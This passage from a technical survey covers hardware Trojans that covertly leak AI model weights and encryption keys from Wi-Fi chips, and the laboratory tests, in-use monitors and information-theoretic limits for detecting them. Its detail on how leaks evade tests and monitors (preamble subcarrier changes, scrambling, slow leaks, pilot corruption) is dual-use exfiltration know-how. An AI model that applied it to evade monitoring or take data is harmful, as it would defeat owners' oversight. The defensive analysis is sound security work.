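For example, suppose the leak has 1% of the noise's power and each leaked bit covers 10,000 samples. When the rogue receiver uses the code to add up those samples, the signal becomes 100 times as powerful as the noise. A tester without the code can't add them up this way. However, spreading each bit over so many samples slows the leak. A radio that sends 20 million samples per second would leak 250 bytes per second. At that rate, leaking one copy of MobileNetV3-Large, the largest model that Barbaza and colleagues leaked over Wi-Fi, would take about a day.

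Antonopoulos and colleagues describe a test for such leaks that measures the device's supply current and needs no golden chip. The tester makes the device repeat an operation until its behaviour settles into a regular cycle. A low-pass filter then extracts a reference from the recorded current, and software subtracts this reference from the recording. The remainder should be noise, plus any Trojan activity.

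The software divides the remainder into narrow frequency ranges called bins. Regular activity can appear only at the cycle's frequency and its multiples, so the software counts a violation whenever any other bin exceeds three standard deviations of the noise. The test's developers collected 240 spectra from a commercial multiprocessor board, half of them with a Trojan active. No clean spectrum had more than 3 violations, and every infected one had more than 380.

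That is a very wide gap, but all the spectra came from one type of board. The test also depends on the Trojan's activity being out of step with the repeated operation. If the Trojan leaks the same data in every cycle, its activity falls in the bins that the test excludes. The tester should therefore fill the memory with data that doesn't repeat at the same rate.

### What the standard tests measure on the hard case

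The Trojan that leaks AI model weights over Wi-Fi reduces the amplitude of some subcarriers in the first part of the preamble by 15%, or 1.4 dB. At an SNR of 30 dB, the noise amplitude is about 3% of the signal's, so the change is about five times as large as the noise.

The EVM test misses the Trojan because it doesn't cover the part of the frame that the Trojan alters. In MathWorks' *802.11ac Transmitter Measurements*, the software uses a training sequence, which follows the first part of the preamble, to correct the frame data for distortion between transmitter and receiver. It then calculates the EVM from the frame data alone. MathWorks' *Wi-Fi 8 Transmitter Measurements*, which follows a draft of the next Wi-Fi standard, also calculates the EVM from the frame data. The spectral flatness test misses the Trojan too, because it uses the same training sequence, which the Trojan doesn't alter.

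The table shows the expected effect on each test if the leaked byte weakens four of the 12 subcarriers (the average for random data) and the frame carries 1,500 bytes at 54 megabits per second.

| Test | What it covers | Effect of the Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Output power | The whole frame | Falls by 0.013 dB |
| Spectral mask | Mainly frequencies outside the channel | No increase expected |
| EVM | Frame data | None |
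| Spectral flatness | A later training sequence | None |
| Bit error rate | Frame data | None measured at a 15% reduction |

The 0.013 dB figure is so small because the altered part lasts only 8 of the frame's 244 microseconds. The power falls by 0.42 dB during those 8 microseconds, and even that drop could easily pass as ordinary variation between chips.

Applying the EVM formula to the first part of the preamble would give a result between 7% and 9%, depending on how the software sets the reference level. That is well above Wi-Fi's 5.6% limit for frame data at this speed. The Trojan passes the standard tests because none of them checks the individual subcarriers in this part of the frame.

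Statistical fingerprinting can fail for the same reason. Abdelazim and colleagues report that the method that exposed the Trojans in the encryption chip failed on the Wi-Fi preamble leak. They attribute the failure to the receiver's channel correction, which treats the Trojan's changes as effects of the radio path. But the earlier fingerprints also relied on total transmitted power, which this Trojan hardly changes. A fingerprint made from the 12 subcarrier amplitudes would contain much more information about the Trojan.

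### Can a defender read the preamble?

Barbaza and colleagues used a bladeRF board, a software-defined radio that anyone can buy, as their rogue receiver. It ran an open-source Wi-Fi program, which they modified to keep the first part of the preamble, correct its frequency and phase, and calculate the strength of each subcarrier. They accept that a defender could build a copy of the receiver to analyse the preamble, but reject the idea because designing and fabricating one "exceeds the defender's capabilities." That reason isn't convincing, because they didn't fabricate one themselves.

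*Leaking Wireless ICs via Hardware Trojan-Infected Synchronization* makes the narrower claim that this processing is too demanding for ordinary receivers during use. That may be true, but a laboratory can save the samples and analyse them later on a computer. Abdelazim and colleagues have already recorded infected preambles over a cable, using one bladeRF board as both transmitter and receiver.

The correct preamble values are easy to find. IEEE's *Annex E proposed text* (1999) gives a worked example that generates the sequence, and Keysight's *ofdm signal structure* lists the 12 subcarriers. Keysight's measurement software can also synchronise with the unaltered second part of the preamble, as its *Channel Estimation Sequence (802.11a/g/j/p OFDM)* explains.

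The measurement is also precise enough to detect a 15% reduction in a subcarrier's amplitude. To read each bit, Barbaza and colleagues' receiver compared the amplitude with a threshold 7.5% below normal. At an SNR of 20 dB, it misread about 7 bits in 10,000. If the errors came from normally distributed noise, a single reading of one subcarrier had a standard deviation of about 2.4%. At 30 dB, that would fall to about 0.74%, so a 15% reduction would be about 20 standard deviations. These standard deviations are smaller than expected from the overall SNR because this part of the preamble concentrates its power in 12 of the 64 frequency slots and repeats the same short pattern ten times.

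Barbaza and colleagues' stronger objection is that an attacker could use a different encoding, and a defender who doesn't know the encoding won't know what to look for. A signal that is too weak to measure requires less noise, more averaging or a better reference, but to find one with an unfamiliar encoding, the tester has to check parts of the frame that the standard tests ignore.

### A cabled test for the preamble

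The tester needs a device that can load chosen weights, a software-defined radio and a computer. The test has four steps.

1. The tester connects the antenna port to the software-defined radio through a cable and an attenuator, which weakens the signal to a safe level. The recording should have an SNR of at least 30 dB. If the device has several antenna ports, the tester measures each one separately.
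2. The tester fills the weight memory with copies of one byte and makes the device send a few thousand frames at a fixed power and on a fixed channel. The tester then alternates between this byte and a different one, as in the comparison of power measurements.
3. For each frame, software calculates the amplitude of the 12 subcarriers in the first part of the preamble, |*S*ₖ|, and of the same subcarriers in the second part, |*L*ₖ|.
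4. The software divides one by the other and compares the results with the standard. It also compares the averages for the two bytes.

The ratio in the last step is

*R*ₖ = |*S*ₖ|/|*L*ₖ|

For an ideal transmitter, *R*ₖ is about 2.08 on all 12 subcarriers. It falls to about 1.77 on a subcarrier that the Trojan has weakened by 15%. Dividing by the second part of the preamble cancels most of the effects of the cable and the chip's filters, which change both parts in the same way. The power amplifier may still be settling at the start of a frame, but that should affect all 12 subcarriers by a similar amount, whereas the Trojan weakens only some of them.

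A threshold 7.5% below the normal ratio would be about ten standard deviations from both the clean and the weakened value, so noise alone should almost never cause an error. One frame would be enough to detect the Trojan if the byte it carries weakens at least one subcarrier. With a few thousand frames carrying different bytes, the tester would be very unlikely to miss this Trojan.

The comparison between bytes can reveal much smaller reductions. To detect a difference of 0.1% with 5% false positive and false negative rates, the tester needs about 1,200 frames per byte, which takes less than half a second at 3,105 frames per second. Because the tester is comparing 12 subcarriers and perhaps many pairs of bytes, some differences will appear by chance. The tester should treat a difference as evidence only if it reappears in a second recording.

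An attacker could defeat the comparison of averages by scrambling the weights before leaking them, so that the leaked bits look random whichever byte the tester loaded. The tester should therefore also plot the individual readings for each subcarrier. On a clean chip, the readings should form one narrow peak. If the Trojan uses a 15% reduction, they will form two peaks, however it scrambles the data.

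Barbaza and colleagues didn't try this test, and the noise figures come from their two boards. Another chip model may have a less accurate preamble, for instance because its designer rounded the stored values more coarsely, so the tester should measure several models, and several units of each, before choosing a threshold. If the device has no antenna connector, the tester can put it in a shielded box with a receiving antenna. Reflections inside the box will affect the two parts of the preamble almost equally, so the ratio should still work.

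### Other places to hide data

A leak can use almost any property of a frame, so the tester should compare more than the preamble. The table, adapted from Abdelazim and colleagues, lists published leaks and the measurements that can reveal them. The cyclic prefix in one row is a copy of the end of each data symbol, which the transmitter places at the symbol's beginning.

| Where the Trojan hides data | What the tester can measure |
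|---|---|
| Phase of the preamble's subcarriers | Their I/Q points |
| Carrier frequency of each symbol | Changes in frequency over time |
| Extra subcarriers | Whether the number matches the frame's header |
| Cyclic prefix | Whether it matches the last 16 samples of its symbol |
| I/Q points in the frame data | EVM |
| Power of the whole transmission | Statistical comparison with golden chips |
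| Spread-spectrum signal | Frequency spectrum |
| Time between frames | No effective test reported |

A more general method is to reconstruct the frame. Software decodes the recording, uses the recovered bits to calculate what an ideal transmitter would have sent, and subtracts this from the recording. The remainder contains noise, the chip's imperfections and any added signal. The tester then checks whether the remainder changes with the weights. The tester doesn't need to guess how a leak is encoded, although a very weak, scrambled leak could still go undetected.

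Changing the model weights won't reveal a Trojan that leaks an encryption key, so the tester should also repeat the comparison with different keys. If the chip has Bluetooth or another radio as well as Wi-Fi, each one needs its own test. A Trojan can also leak data by changing when frames start without altering the frames themselves, so the tester should compare start times separately.

Jin, Maliuk and Makris point out in *Post-Deployment Trust Evaluation in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* that tests after fabrication can't detect a dormant Trojan that activates only once the device is in service. A laboratory recording of the device's signal won't contain the leak. The Trojan could wait for a particular incoming message, or for more frames than a tester is likely to record, and then leak a 16-byte key in 16 frames. Someone would have to record the signal during those frames to catch it.

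## Monitoring transmissions while the device is in use

Monitoring a device's frames during normal use can catch a Trojan that stays dormant in the laboratory. In simulations, Jin and colleagues compared 1,000 clean copies of an encryption chip with two groups of 1,000 infected copies, each group containing a different Trojan. Both Trojans stay dormant until a counter finishes, then leak the key. While the Trojans were dormant, the three groups overlapped in transmitted power and in two currents inside the transmitter. Once the Trojans became active, the two currents together separated nearly all the infected chips from the clean ones, although neither current could do so alone.

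Monitoring is also harder than a laboratory test because the tester usually can't load chosen weights while the device is working, and because walls, people and other radios distort the signal as it travels through the air to the monitor.

### Where to put the monitor

Abdelazim and colleagues consider three places for a monitor: the suspect chip, a remote server, and the receiver at the other end of the link. They reject the suspect chip because whoever inserted the Trojan could also alter the monitor so that it never raises an alarm.

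A server is out of that attacker's reach, but a monitor has to send it the signal. If the monitor records 640 I/Q samples from each frame, with 12 bits each for I and Q, then 3,500 frames per second produce about 54 megabits per second, as much as the Wi-Fi link itself carries. Sending only occasional frames takes much less capacity but can miss an intermittent leak. The recordings also contain the device's ordinary data, which the owner may not want to share. The suspect device shouldn't do the recording, because an infected device could send the server clean frames.

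Abdelazim and colleagues therefore put their monitor in the receiver. It takes samples as soon as the receiver has digitised them and runs alongside the normal processing, so it doesn't slow the link. If it detects a leak, the receiver stops communicating and warns the transmitter. The method assumes that the owner controls a trustworthy receiver. If one company made the chips at both ends, it could have tampered with both. A separate radio from another supplier avoids this problem, as long as it is close enough to pick up the frames.

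| Location | Who could tamper with the monitor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect chip | Whoever inserted the Trojan | The alarm may never sound |
| Receiver | The receiver's designer or foundry | Needs a trustworthy receiver with extra hardware |
| Separate radio | That radio's supplier | Extra equipment, which must be within range |
| Remote server | The server's operator, or whoever sends the samples | Heavy data traffic and loss of privacy |

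A nearby monitor can also respond faster than one in the cloud. Abdelazim and colleagues cite median round-trip times of up to 60 milliseconds for cloud servers and about 20 for nearby ones. At 3,500 frames per second, a Trojan that leaks one byte per frame would leak 210 bytes in 60 milliseconds and 70 in 20. Stopping the leak after either delay would protect most of an AI model but not a 16-byte encryption key.

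### Checks inside the chip

A monitor on the suspect chip can measure things that a distant receiver can't, such as the transmitter's supply current. Jin and colleagues tried to make such a monitor harder to evade by leaving part of it blank until after manufacture. The chip's owner then loads a test pattern and the settings of a small neural network, neither of which the attacker could have known when designing the Trojan. When the user requests a check, the chip transmits the pattern, two sensors measure currents, and the neural network classifies the measurements as normal or abnormal.

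The neural network, trained only on clean chips, raised false alarms on 0.1% to 0.2% of the chips with dormant Trojans. It missed 2.8% of the chips on which a Trojan was changing the signal's amplitude, and none on which a Trojan was changing its frequency. The network was built as a physical chip, but the currents were simulated.

An attacker could still defeat this check without knowing the pattern. The chip uses a control signal to switch from encrypted data to the test pattern, so a Trojan connected to that signal could stop leaking until the check ended. A Trojan could also override the neural network's output with a normal result.

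Continuous checking would at least keep a Trojan from evading detection simply by pausing during tests. The dissertation *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* describes a chip that continuously extracts a side-channel fingerprint during operation and evaluates it with an on-chip neural network. Abdelazim and colleagues describe a related method in which the chip continually checks a feature of its power supply that should stay constant during normal operation. *Trusted and Secure Design of Analog/RF ICs*, by Subramani, Volanis and colleagues, describes R2D2, a monitor that counts how often selected wires switch. It can detect someone charging the capacitor trigger A2, but the designer has to choose the right wires and set a threshold above ordinary activity.

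Any monitor that takes its baseline for normal behavior from the suspect chip has particular trouble detecting always-on Trojans, because the leak is already present during training and becomes part of that baseline.

### How a receiver cancels the evidence

Radio waves reflect off walls and furniture, which strengthens some subcarriers and weakens others. A Wi-Fi receiver measures this distortion using the second part of the preamble. For each subcarrier,

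*y* = *hx* + *n*

where *x* is the correct value, *y* is the received value, *h* is the effect of the path through the air, known as the channel, and *n* is noise. The receiver estimates *h* by dividing *y* by *x*, then divides the frame data by that estimate to undo the distortion.

If a Trojan in the analogue front end multiplies the whole transmission by *T*, the receiver gets

*y* = *hTx* + *n*

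and can calculate only the product *hT*. Suppose the channel halves a subcarrier's amplitude and the Trojan reduces it by a further 5%. The receiver measures 0.475, divides the frame data by 0.475, and recovers the correct values. It has cancelled the Trojan's change along with the effect of the room.

Subramani, Helal and colleagues built two Trojans of this kind in *Amplitude-Modulating Analog/RF Hardware Trojans in Wireless Networks* (2020). One switches between two resistors at the input of the power amplifier, which lowers the transmitted power by 5% when the leaked bit is 0. The other changes the gain of the transmitter's adjustable amplifiers. Both passed the spectral mask and EVM tests. The team also tried fingerprinting, using a one-class classifier trained on the transmitted power of simulated clean transmitters, but it correctly identified only 50% of other clean transmitters and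 40% of those with the resistor Trojan.

### Separating the Trojan from the room

Adaptive Channel Estimation (ACE), the defence that Subramani and colleagues propose, separates *h* from *T* by how quickly each one changes. A Trojan can change the power from one frame to the next, while indoor channels change more slowly. At 2.4 GHz, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, and the pattern of reflections changes substantially over about half that distance. Someone walking at one metre per second takes about 60 milliseconds to move that far, long enough for a busy device to send 200 frames.

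ACE works in four steps.

1. The receiver estimates the channel on each subcarrier from the second part of every frame's preamble.
2. ACE averages successive estimates to reduce noise. If a new estimate is close to the current average, ACE lengthens the averaging window. If the difference is too large for noise to explain, ACE starts a new window, so that it doesn't blur a sudden change.
3. ACE calculates a slower average over about 3 milliseconds and adjusts that period according to how quickly the average changes. It treats the slow average as the channel and removes it from the result of step 2.
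4. The remainder should be the Trojan's effect, *T*. ACE combines the remainders from all the subcarriers and compares the result with a threshold.

The team tested ACE over the air with the radios 0.5 and 3 metres apart, and then 7 metres apart in adjacent rooms. They plotted the remainder as a colour map, which was nearly uniform for clean transmissions and showed clear steps for both Trojans. The steps remained visible when a Trojan changed its leak rate between 1 and 100 bits per second, and when it used four power levels 0.5 dB apart. ACE did not need a golden chip or any knowledge of how the Trojan encoded its data.

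These results show that the changes can be visible, but the team gives no false-alarm or miss rate. The averaging period is also a problem. At one bit per second, a Trojan holds each power level for at least a second, over 300 times as long as the 3-millisecond average. An average that short would settle at the Trojan's new level, and ACE would then remove that level as part of the channel. The adjustment in step 3 presumably lengthens the period enough to prevent this, but the room is more likely to change during a longer period.

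Clean devices can also cause sudden changes, because many adjust their transmit power as conditions change. An attacker could instead try varying the power as slowly as a real channel changes. Leaking a 128-bit key at one bit every ten seconds would take only about 21 minutes, but it would also be hard to distinguish the leak from changes in the room at the rogue receiver.

Barbaza and colleagues report that the Trojan that leaks AI model weights over Wi-Fi evades ACE. This is unsurprising, because ACE examines the second part of the preamble and the Trojan alters only the first. A monitor can look for this Trojan by comparing the two parts, as in the cabled laboratory test. They are only microseconds apart, so even a person walking past would affect them almost equally. The rogue receiver instead compares the eight subcarriers that carry leaked bits with the average of the four that the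 Trojan never changes.

### Looking for a pattern in the noise

Channel noise profiling is designed to detect leaks in the frame data. Subramani and colleagues developed it to detect their Trojan that replaces some error-correction bits with leaked bits. As in the laboratory test that reconstructs each frame, the receiver re-encodes the decoded data, subtracts the result from the received signal, and examines the remainder.

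In Wi-Fi's slowest mode, the transmitter represents each bit as +1 or −1. If the Trojan flips a bit, the remainder is about +2 or −2. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With no flipped bits, about 27 of every 10,000 remainders would be above 1.5 or below −1.5. If the Trojan flips 1% of the bits, that number rises to about 111.

The team tested this over the air at distances of 3, 6 and 10 metres, with the transmitter inside an office cubicle for the 10-metre test. Infected transmissions were clearly different from clean ones even when leaked data replaced only 1% of the bits. At 2% replacement, the Trojan leaks 120 kilobits per second, or one copy of MobileNetV3-Large in about 24 minutes of continuous transmission.

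The method needs little more than an extra encoder in the receiver. The team also applied it to a Trojan that moves I/Q points. But the method won't detect the preamble leak, because it examines only the frame data.

### A neural network that checks every frame

A single detector for several kinds of leak would be simpler than a separate method for each. In *Covert Communication Channels Based On Hardware Trojans*, Díaz Rizo, Abdelazim and colleagues (2024) published a dataset of clean Wi-Fi frames and frames with four kinds of covert channel, along with a neural network trained to recognise them. In April 2026, Abdelazim and colleagues described a smaller version of the network that could fit in a receiver.

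For each of the four channels in the table, the third column gives the SNR that the rogue receiver needs to read the leak without errors, as reported in the paper that introduced the channel. The last column gives the SNR above which the network correctly classifies more than 90% of that channel's frames.

| What the Trojan changes | Size of the change in the dataset | SNR to read the leak | SNR to detect it |
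|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of eight preamble subcarriers | 10% | 24 dB | 11 dB |
| Phase of all the preamble subcarriers | One of 256 shifts | 35 dB | 1 dB |
| Position of I/Q points in the frame data | Five points per symbol | 24 dB | 14 dB |
| Amplitude across the frame | 20% | 30 dB | 15.5 dB |

The network receives the 640 I/Q samples of a frame as two rows of numbers. An initial block of filters, learned in training, shortens each row to 128 numbers. Two more layers of filters then detect patterns, and the last layers classify the frame as clean or as containing one of the four leaks. Shortening the input cut the network from 184,265 parameters to 36,851, while its average accuracy at telling infected frames from clean ones fell only from 90.9% to 90.28%. Above 20 dB, its accuracy was over 97%.

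On an FPGA, the detector processed 67 million samples per second, more than three times the sample rate of a standard 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel. It used 0.81 watts, or about 19 watt-hours per day. A mains-powered Wi-Fi access point can easily supply that, but the detector would drain a typical phone battery in about a day. A dedicated chip should use less power.

Comparing the two SNR columns makes detection look easier than it may be in practice. The monitor and the rogue receiver are usually in different places, so the attacker may have a much better signal. The attacker also doesn't need to read the leak without errors. Barbaza and colleagues recovered working models at 20 dB by collecting several copies.

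### What the network may have learned

The dataset comes from a single radio board, whose transmitter fed its own receiver through a cable. This setup is good for comparing leaks under controlled conditions, but it has none of the reflections that make monitoring over the air difficult. The dataset also contains only one clean transmitter. A clean chip with a less accurate transmitter might look infected, particularly because one of the four Trojans is designed to imitate a poor transmitter.

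A more serious limitation is that every Trojan in the dataset repeatedly leaks the same 11 random bytes. Three of the four leak one byte per frame, so the frames from each contain at most 11 of the 256 possible patterns. In 2,000 frames, each pattern appears about 180 times. The network could learn to recognise those patterns but not the other 245.

Real model weights contain many different bytes, some far more often than others. A byte of eight zeros weakens no subcarriers in the preamble leak, so a frame carrying it looks exactly like a clean one. These bytes may be common if many of a model's weights are zero.

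The imitated amplitude leak is also much faster than the real one. The original Trojan leaked only 2.5 or 5 bits per second, so the team built a digital imitation that leaks eight bits in every frame. At 5 bits per second, a device sending 3,500 frames per second would send 700 frames at the same amplitude for each leaked bit. Each of those frames would look like a slightly stronger or weaker ordinary frame, without the changes inside the frame that the network was trained to recognise. ACE, which compares frames over time, is better suited to the original Trojan.

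The 97% figure also depends on how Abdelazim and colleagues split the frames into training and test sets, which they don't explain. For each Trojan and noise level, the dataset combines ten 200-frame recordings to vary the hardware conditions. If they chose the test frames at random from all the frames, both sets would contain frames from the same recordings and with the same leaked bytes. The network could then succeed partly by recognising a recording's phase or frequency error. A stricter test would keep whole recordings, some leaked bytes and at least one board out of training.

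The dataset has four infected frames for every clean one. If the test set has the same mix, a detector that flagged every frame would be 80% accurate, only slightly worse than the network's accuracy of just over 81% at 1 dB.

For the same reason, a network with 97% accuracy could raise false alarms on as many as 15% of clean frames. Abdelazim and colleagues also report results for each class. Above 20 dB, the network recognises over 92% of clean frames, so the false-alarm rate at those levels is below 8%, but the paper doesn't establish that it is as low as 1%. At 13 dB, the network misclassified about 25% of clean frames as infected.

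They argue that the network offers a general defence that can detect even unknown kinds of covert channel. Barbaza and colleagues, in a paper with three of the same authors, warn that it becomes unreliable or misleading when a leak isn't represented in the dataset. The more cautious view fits the evidence better, because the network was trained on all four kinds of leak and the paper reports no test on a kind left out of training. A simple experiment would be to train it on three kinds and test it on the fourth, leaving out each kind in turn.

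A one-class method trains only on clean frames, so its results give some evidence about detecting unfamiliar leaks. The one in this comparison averaged 66.4% accuracy and never exceeded 75%, which is worse than flagging everything. It was a fairly simple classifier, and a better one might do well, but the 97% result isn't evidence of that. Any detector that examines one frame at a time would miss a leak that changes only the time between frames.

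### Thousands of chances for a false alarm

Even a low false-alarm rate per frame produces many alarms. At 3,500 frames per second, a rate of 1% means 35 false alarms per second, or about 3 million per day. A receiver that stopped communicating at the first alarm would do so after an average of 100 clean frames, or less than 30 milliseconds.

The monitor can instead count alarms over many frames. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 clean frames produce about 10 alarms, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If the Trojan leaks in every frame and the monitor detects 97% of infected frames, the count rises to about 970. If the monitor warns the owner only when it counts at least 30 alarms in 1,000 frames, a clean device that transmits continuously would trigger a false warning about once every 16 days. With this threshold, the monitor would nearly always detect a Trojan that leaked in at least 4% of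 frames.

A Trojan that leaks less often is much harder to find. The table compares how long such a Trojan takes to leak a 16-byte key with how long the monitor needs to detect it, given a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss.

| Frames that leak | Alarms per 1,000 frames | Time to leak the key | Time to detect the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | – |
| Every frame | 970 | 5 ms | 0.3 ms |
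| 1 in 10 | 106 | 46 ms | 17 ms |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 4.6 seconds | 35 seconds |

These times are for a single decision. A monitor that runs all day makes many decisions, so it needs a stricter threshold and more frames per decision.

In the last row, the leak adds only about one alarm per 1,000 frames. Detecting it requires a very precise estimate of the normal false-alarm rate, because a rise from 1% to 1.1% caused by interference or a change in temperature would look the same. If the normal rate were constant, the monitor could still protect a large model, since one copy of MobileNetV3-Large would take about 73 days to leak at this rate. But the key would leak before the monitor had collected enough data to detect the Trojan.

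The calculation also assumes that false alarms occur independently from one frame to the next. If the network misclassifies a clean chip's normal imperfections as a Trojan, it may flag nearly every frame, and counting more frames will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

The monitor should count alarms over short periods as well as long ones. If a Trojan activates and leaks a key over 16 consecutive frames, it adds about 16 alarms to the usual 10 false alarms per 1,000 frames, usually too few to reach the threshold of 30. In a window of 20 frames, though, 15 or more alarms would stand out clearly. An attacker who expects this can spread the leak out. At one leaked byte per million frames, leaking the key would take about 76 minutes, and the 16 altered frames would be hidden among about 160,000 false alarms.

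## How well any radio test can do

A monitor that counts alarms can miss a Trojan that leaks a key slowly enough. A better detector might catch the leak, but information theory limits how much any detector can extract from a noisy recording. The theory also limits the attacker, because a leak that no detector can find has to be very slow.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

The monitor receives *n* numbers, two for each I/Q sample, and has to decide whether they contain only noise or also a weak hidden signal. Let *α* be the probability of a false alarm and *β* the probability of a miss. Deciding by coin toss gives *α* + *β* = 1, so the signal is effectively undetectable if no test can bring the sum much below 1.

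How far a test can bring it down depends on the relative entropy, which measures how much evidence a recording provides on average. If a recording *x* has probability density *p*₀(*x*) without the hidden signal and *p*₁(*x*) with it, the relative entropy is

*D* = ∫ *p*₀(*x*) ln(*p*₀(*x*)/*p*₁(*x*)) d*x*

It is zero if the hidden signal makes no difference to the recordings, and it grows as the two cases become easier to tell apart. If the numbers are independent, their contributions add up. Every possible test then obeys

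*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − √(*D*/2)

With *D* = 0.02, for example, the sum is at least 0.9. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore miss the leak at least 85% of the time, whatever software it runs.

### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses this bound to calculate how much a sender can hide. Let *ρ* be the hidden signal's power divided by the noise power. If the hidden signal resembles noise, the monitor sees slightly stronger noise. For small *ρ*, each number contributes about *ρ*²/4 to the relative entropy, so *D* ≈ *nρ*²/4. To keep *D* fixed as *n* grows, the sender has to reduce *ρ* in proportion to 1/√*n*.

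A rogue receiver with the same noise as the monitor can extract about *ρ*/(2 ln 2) bits from each number. The total is therefore

hidden bits ≈ *nρ*/(2 ln 2) = √(*nD*)/ln 2

which grows only with the square root of *n*. Halving the hidden signal's power halves the data but quarters the evidence, so a patient attacker has an advantage, though a limited one.

A 20-megahertz Wi-Fi channel carries about 40 million numbers per second. The table shows how much a Trojan could hide while keeping *α* + *β* at 0.9 or above.

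| Continuous transmission | Numbers observed | Hidden bits | Hidden bits per million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 40 million | 1,290 | 32 |
| 100 seconds | 4 billion | 12,900 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 seconds | 400 billion | 129,000 | 0.32 |

A hundred times more traffic allows only ten times more hidden data. At this level of secrecy, a 128-bit key would leak in about 10 milliseconds and the quantised digit-reading model in about 40 hours. MobileNetV3-Large, which Barbaza and colleagues' Trojan can leak in two hours, would take about 590 years.

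Bash and colleagues also proved that if the sender tries to hide data faster than the square-root law allows, then over a long enough recording either the monitor detects it almost every time or the rogue receiver can't read it reliably. The monitor can do this by measuring average power, without knowing the Trojan's code. If a leak has 1% of the noise's power, a monitor that knows its noise level exactly needs about 216,000 recorded numbers, or 5 milliseconds of signal, to get its false-alarm and miss rates down to 5% each.

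The proof that a transmission can be hidden relies on the sender and the rogue receiver sharing a secret code. According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), they don't need the code if the rogue receiver gets a better signal than the monitor.

The original theorem compares a hidden signal with silence, whereas a Trojan usually hides its data in a signal that the device is sending anyway. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, covered this case. Their monitor subtracts its best estimate of the ordinary signal and tests the remainder. The square-root law still holds, but the maximum is now

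hidden bits ≈ (*σ*₀²/*σ*ᵣ²) × √(*nD*)/ln 2

where *σ*₀² is the power of the remainder on a clean device and *σ*ᵣ² is the rogue receiver's noise power. Any error in the subtraction increases *σ*₀² and gives the Trojan more room.

### Corrupting the pilots

*Pilot-Attacks Can Enable Positive-Rate Covert Communications of Wireless Hardware Trojans* (Bakirtas, Bloch and Erkip, 2024) shows how a Trojan can create such an error deliberately. Receivers estimate the path through the air from pilots, which are symbols with known values, such as the second part of Wi-Fi's preamble. In the paper's model, the Trojan strengthens the pilots by a factor of 1 + *ε*. The receiver doesn't know how much the path weakens the signal, so it mistakes the stronger pilots for a better path. Longer pilots don't solve the problem, because the relative entropy never exceeds 2*ε*².

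The receiver then decodes the frame data, uses its wrong estimate to reconstruct the ordinary signal, and subtracts it. The remainder contains an error with *ε*² times the ordinary signal's power. If this error alone exceeds the alarm threshold, the receiver raises an alarm whether or not the Trojan is leaking, so the alarm is not evidence of a leak. The Trojan can then leak at a constant rate per symbol. If the receiver tolerates no lasting deviation in the pilots, the square-root law applies again.

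In one of their examples, the ordinary signal is 20 times as powerful as the noise and carries about 3.5 bits per symbol, 80% of what the link could carry. Under their formulas, the Trojan can leak about 0.6 bits per symbol by making the pilots about 14% stronger.

This is a real weakness in how receivers work, but "covert" has an odd meaning here, because an owner whose monitor raised an alarm on every frame would presumably look for the cause. The Trojan also has to know both radio paths exactly, and the receiver has to test the pilots and the frame data separately. Bakirtas and colleagues assumed separate testing to keep the mathematics manageable.

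### The transmitter Trojan channel

*The Transmitter Trojan Channel* (Farahnak-Ghazani and Nosratinia, 2026) calculates how much a Trojan can leak if it doesn't have to be undetectable. Their Trojan combines each ordinary symbol with a symbol from its own code, which a small circuit could do. The legitimate receiver keeps using the decoder designed for a clean transmitter.

Suppose the transmitter has power *P*, both receivers have noise power *σ*², and the Trojan diverts a fraction *a* of the transmitter's power to the leak. The maximum rates, in bits per number, are

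leak: ½ log₂(1 + *aP*/*σ*²)

ordinary data: ½ log₂(1 + (1 − *a*)*P*/(*σ*² + *aP*))

At an SNR of 20 dB, diverting 0.1% of the power gives a leak rate of 0.069 bits per number, or about 2.75 megabits per second, which is enough to leak MobileNetV3-Large in about a minute. The ordinary link's maximum rate falls by 2%, so a link with some spare capacity would keep working. Farahnak-Ghazani and Nosratinia also proved that a Trojan of this kind can't leak faster with the same power. If the rogue receiver's signal is too poor to decode and remove the ordinary data, the maximum leak rate falls to about a hundredth of this.

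They also derived error exponents. An exponent of *E* means the probability of an error shrinks roughly as *e*^(−*nE*). In the example above, a Trojan that leaked at half its maximum rate in blocks of 5,000 numbers could keep errors below one block in a billion. But the proof uses randomly generated codes, and a code for blocks of that length would have about 2¹⁷² entries. A small Trojan would need a much simpler code, and would probably leak more slowly or less reliably as a result.

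The detection exponents are more favorable to the tester. Farahnak-Ghazani and Nosratinia consider two monitors, both given the ordinary data. The first is also given how the Trojan changes the signal's statistics on average, while the second has only a description of a clean signal and checks whether what is left after subtracting the ordinary data has the right power. With suitable thresholds, both monitors' error rates fall exponentially as the recording gets longer. In the same example, every extra 1,000 numbers cuts the first monitor's chance of a miss about tenfold once the recording is long enough. Wi-Fi sends 1,000 numbers in 25 microseconds, so the Trojan can leak a model in a minute only if nobody runs such a test.

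### What a tester can change

A tester in a laboratory can change the conditions that these theorems assume. Connecting the device by cable removes most of the noise, and Bash and colleagues note that a sender couldn't hide a signal in a completely noiseless recording. The tester can also choose the data that the device sends and so knows exactly what to subtract from the recording.

A tester with an independent reference can detect the pilot attack. With a calibrated cable, the tester knows how strong the pilots should be. Over the air, a monitor can estimate the path a second time from the decoded frame data, which the Trojan hasn't strengthened. With 64 pilot symbols and 1,000 data symbols at the SNR in Bakirtas and colleagues' example, noise would shift the ratio of the two estimates by about 2%, so pilots that were 14% too strong would stand out in a single frame.

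The tester may also be able to make the Trojan repeat its hidden signal. Bash and colleagues' sender never reuses its secret, but a small Trojan would probably generate its code from a stored key. If resetting the chip restarts the code, loading the same weights and sending the same data after each reset will produce the same hidden signal. The tester can then average the recordings to reduce the noise and compare that average with one for different weights.

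The cable helps less if the transmitter is imperfect. The table applies Ahmadi and colleagues' formula to a rogue receiver with an SNR of 20 dB. In the last row, the clean transmitter adds unpredictable distortion with 0.1% of the signal's power, and this distortion affects both the tester and the rogue receiver.

| Monitor | Time to hide a 128-bit key | Time to hide the quantised digit reader |
|---|---|---|
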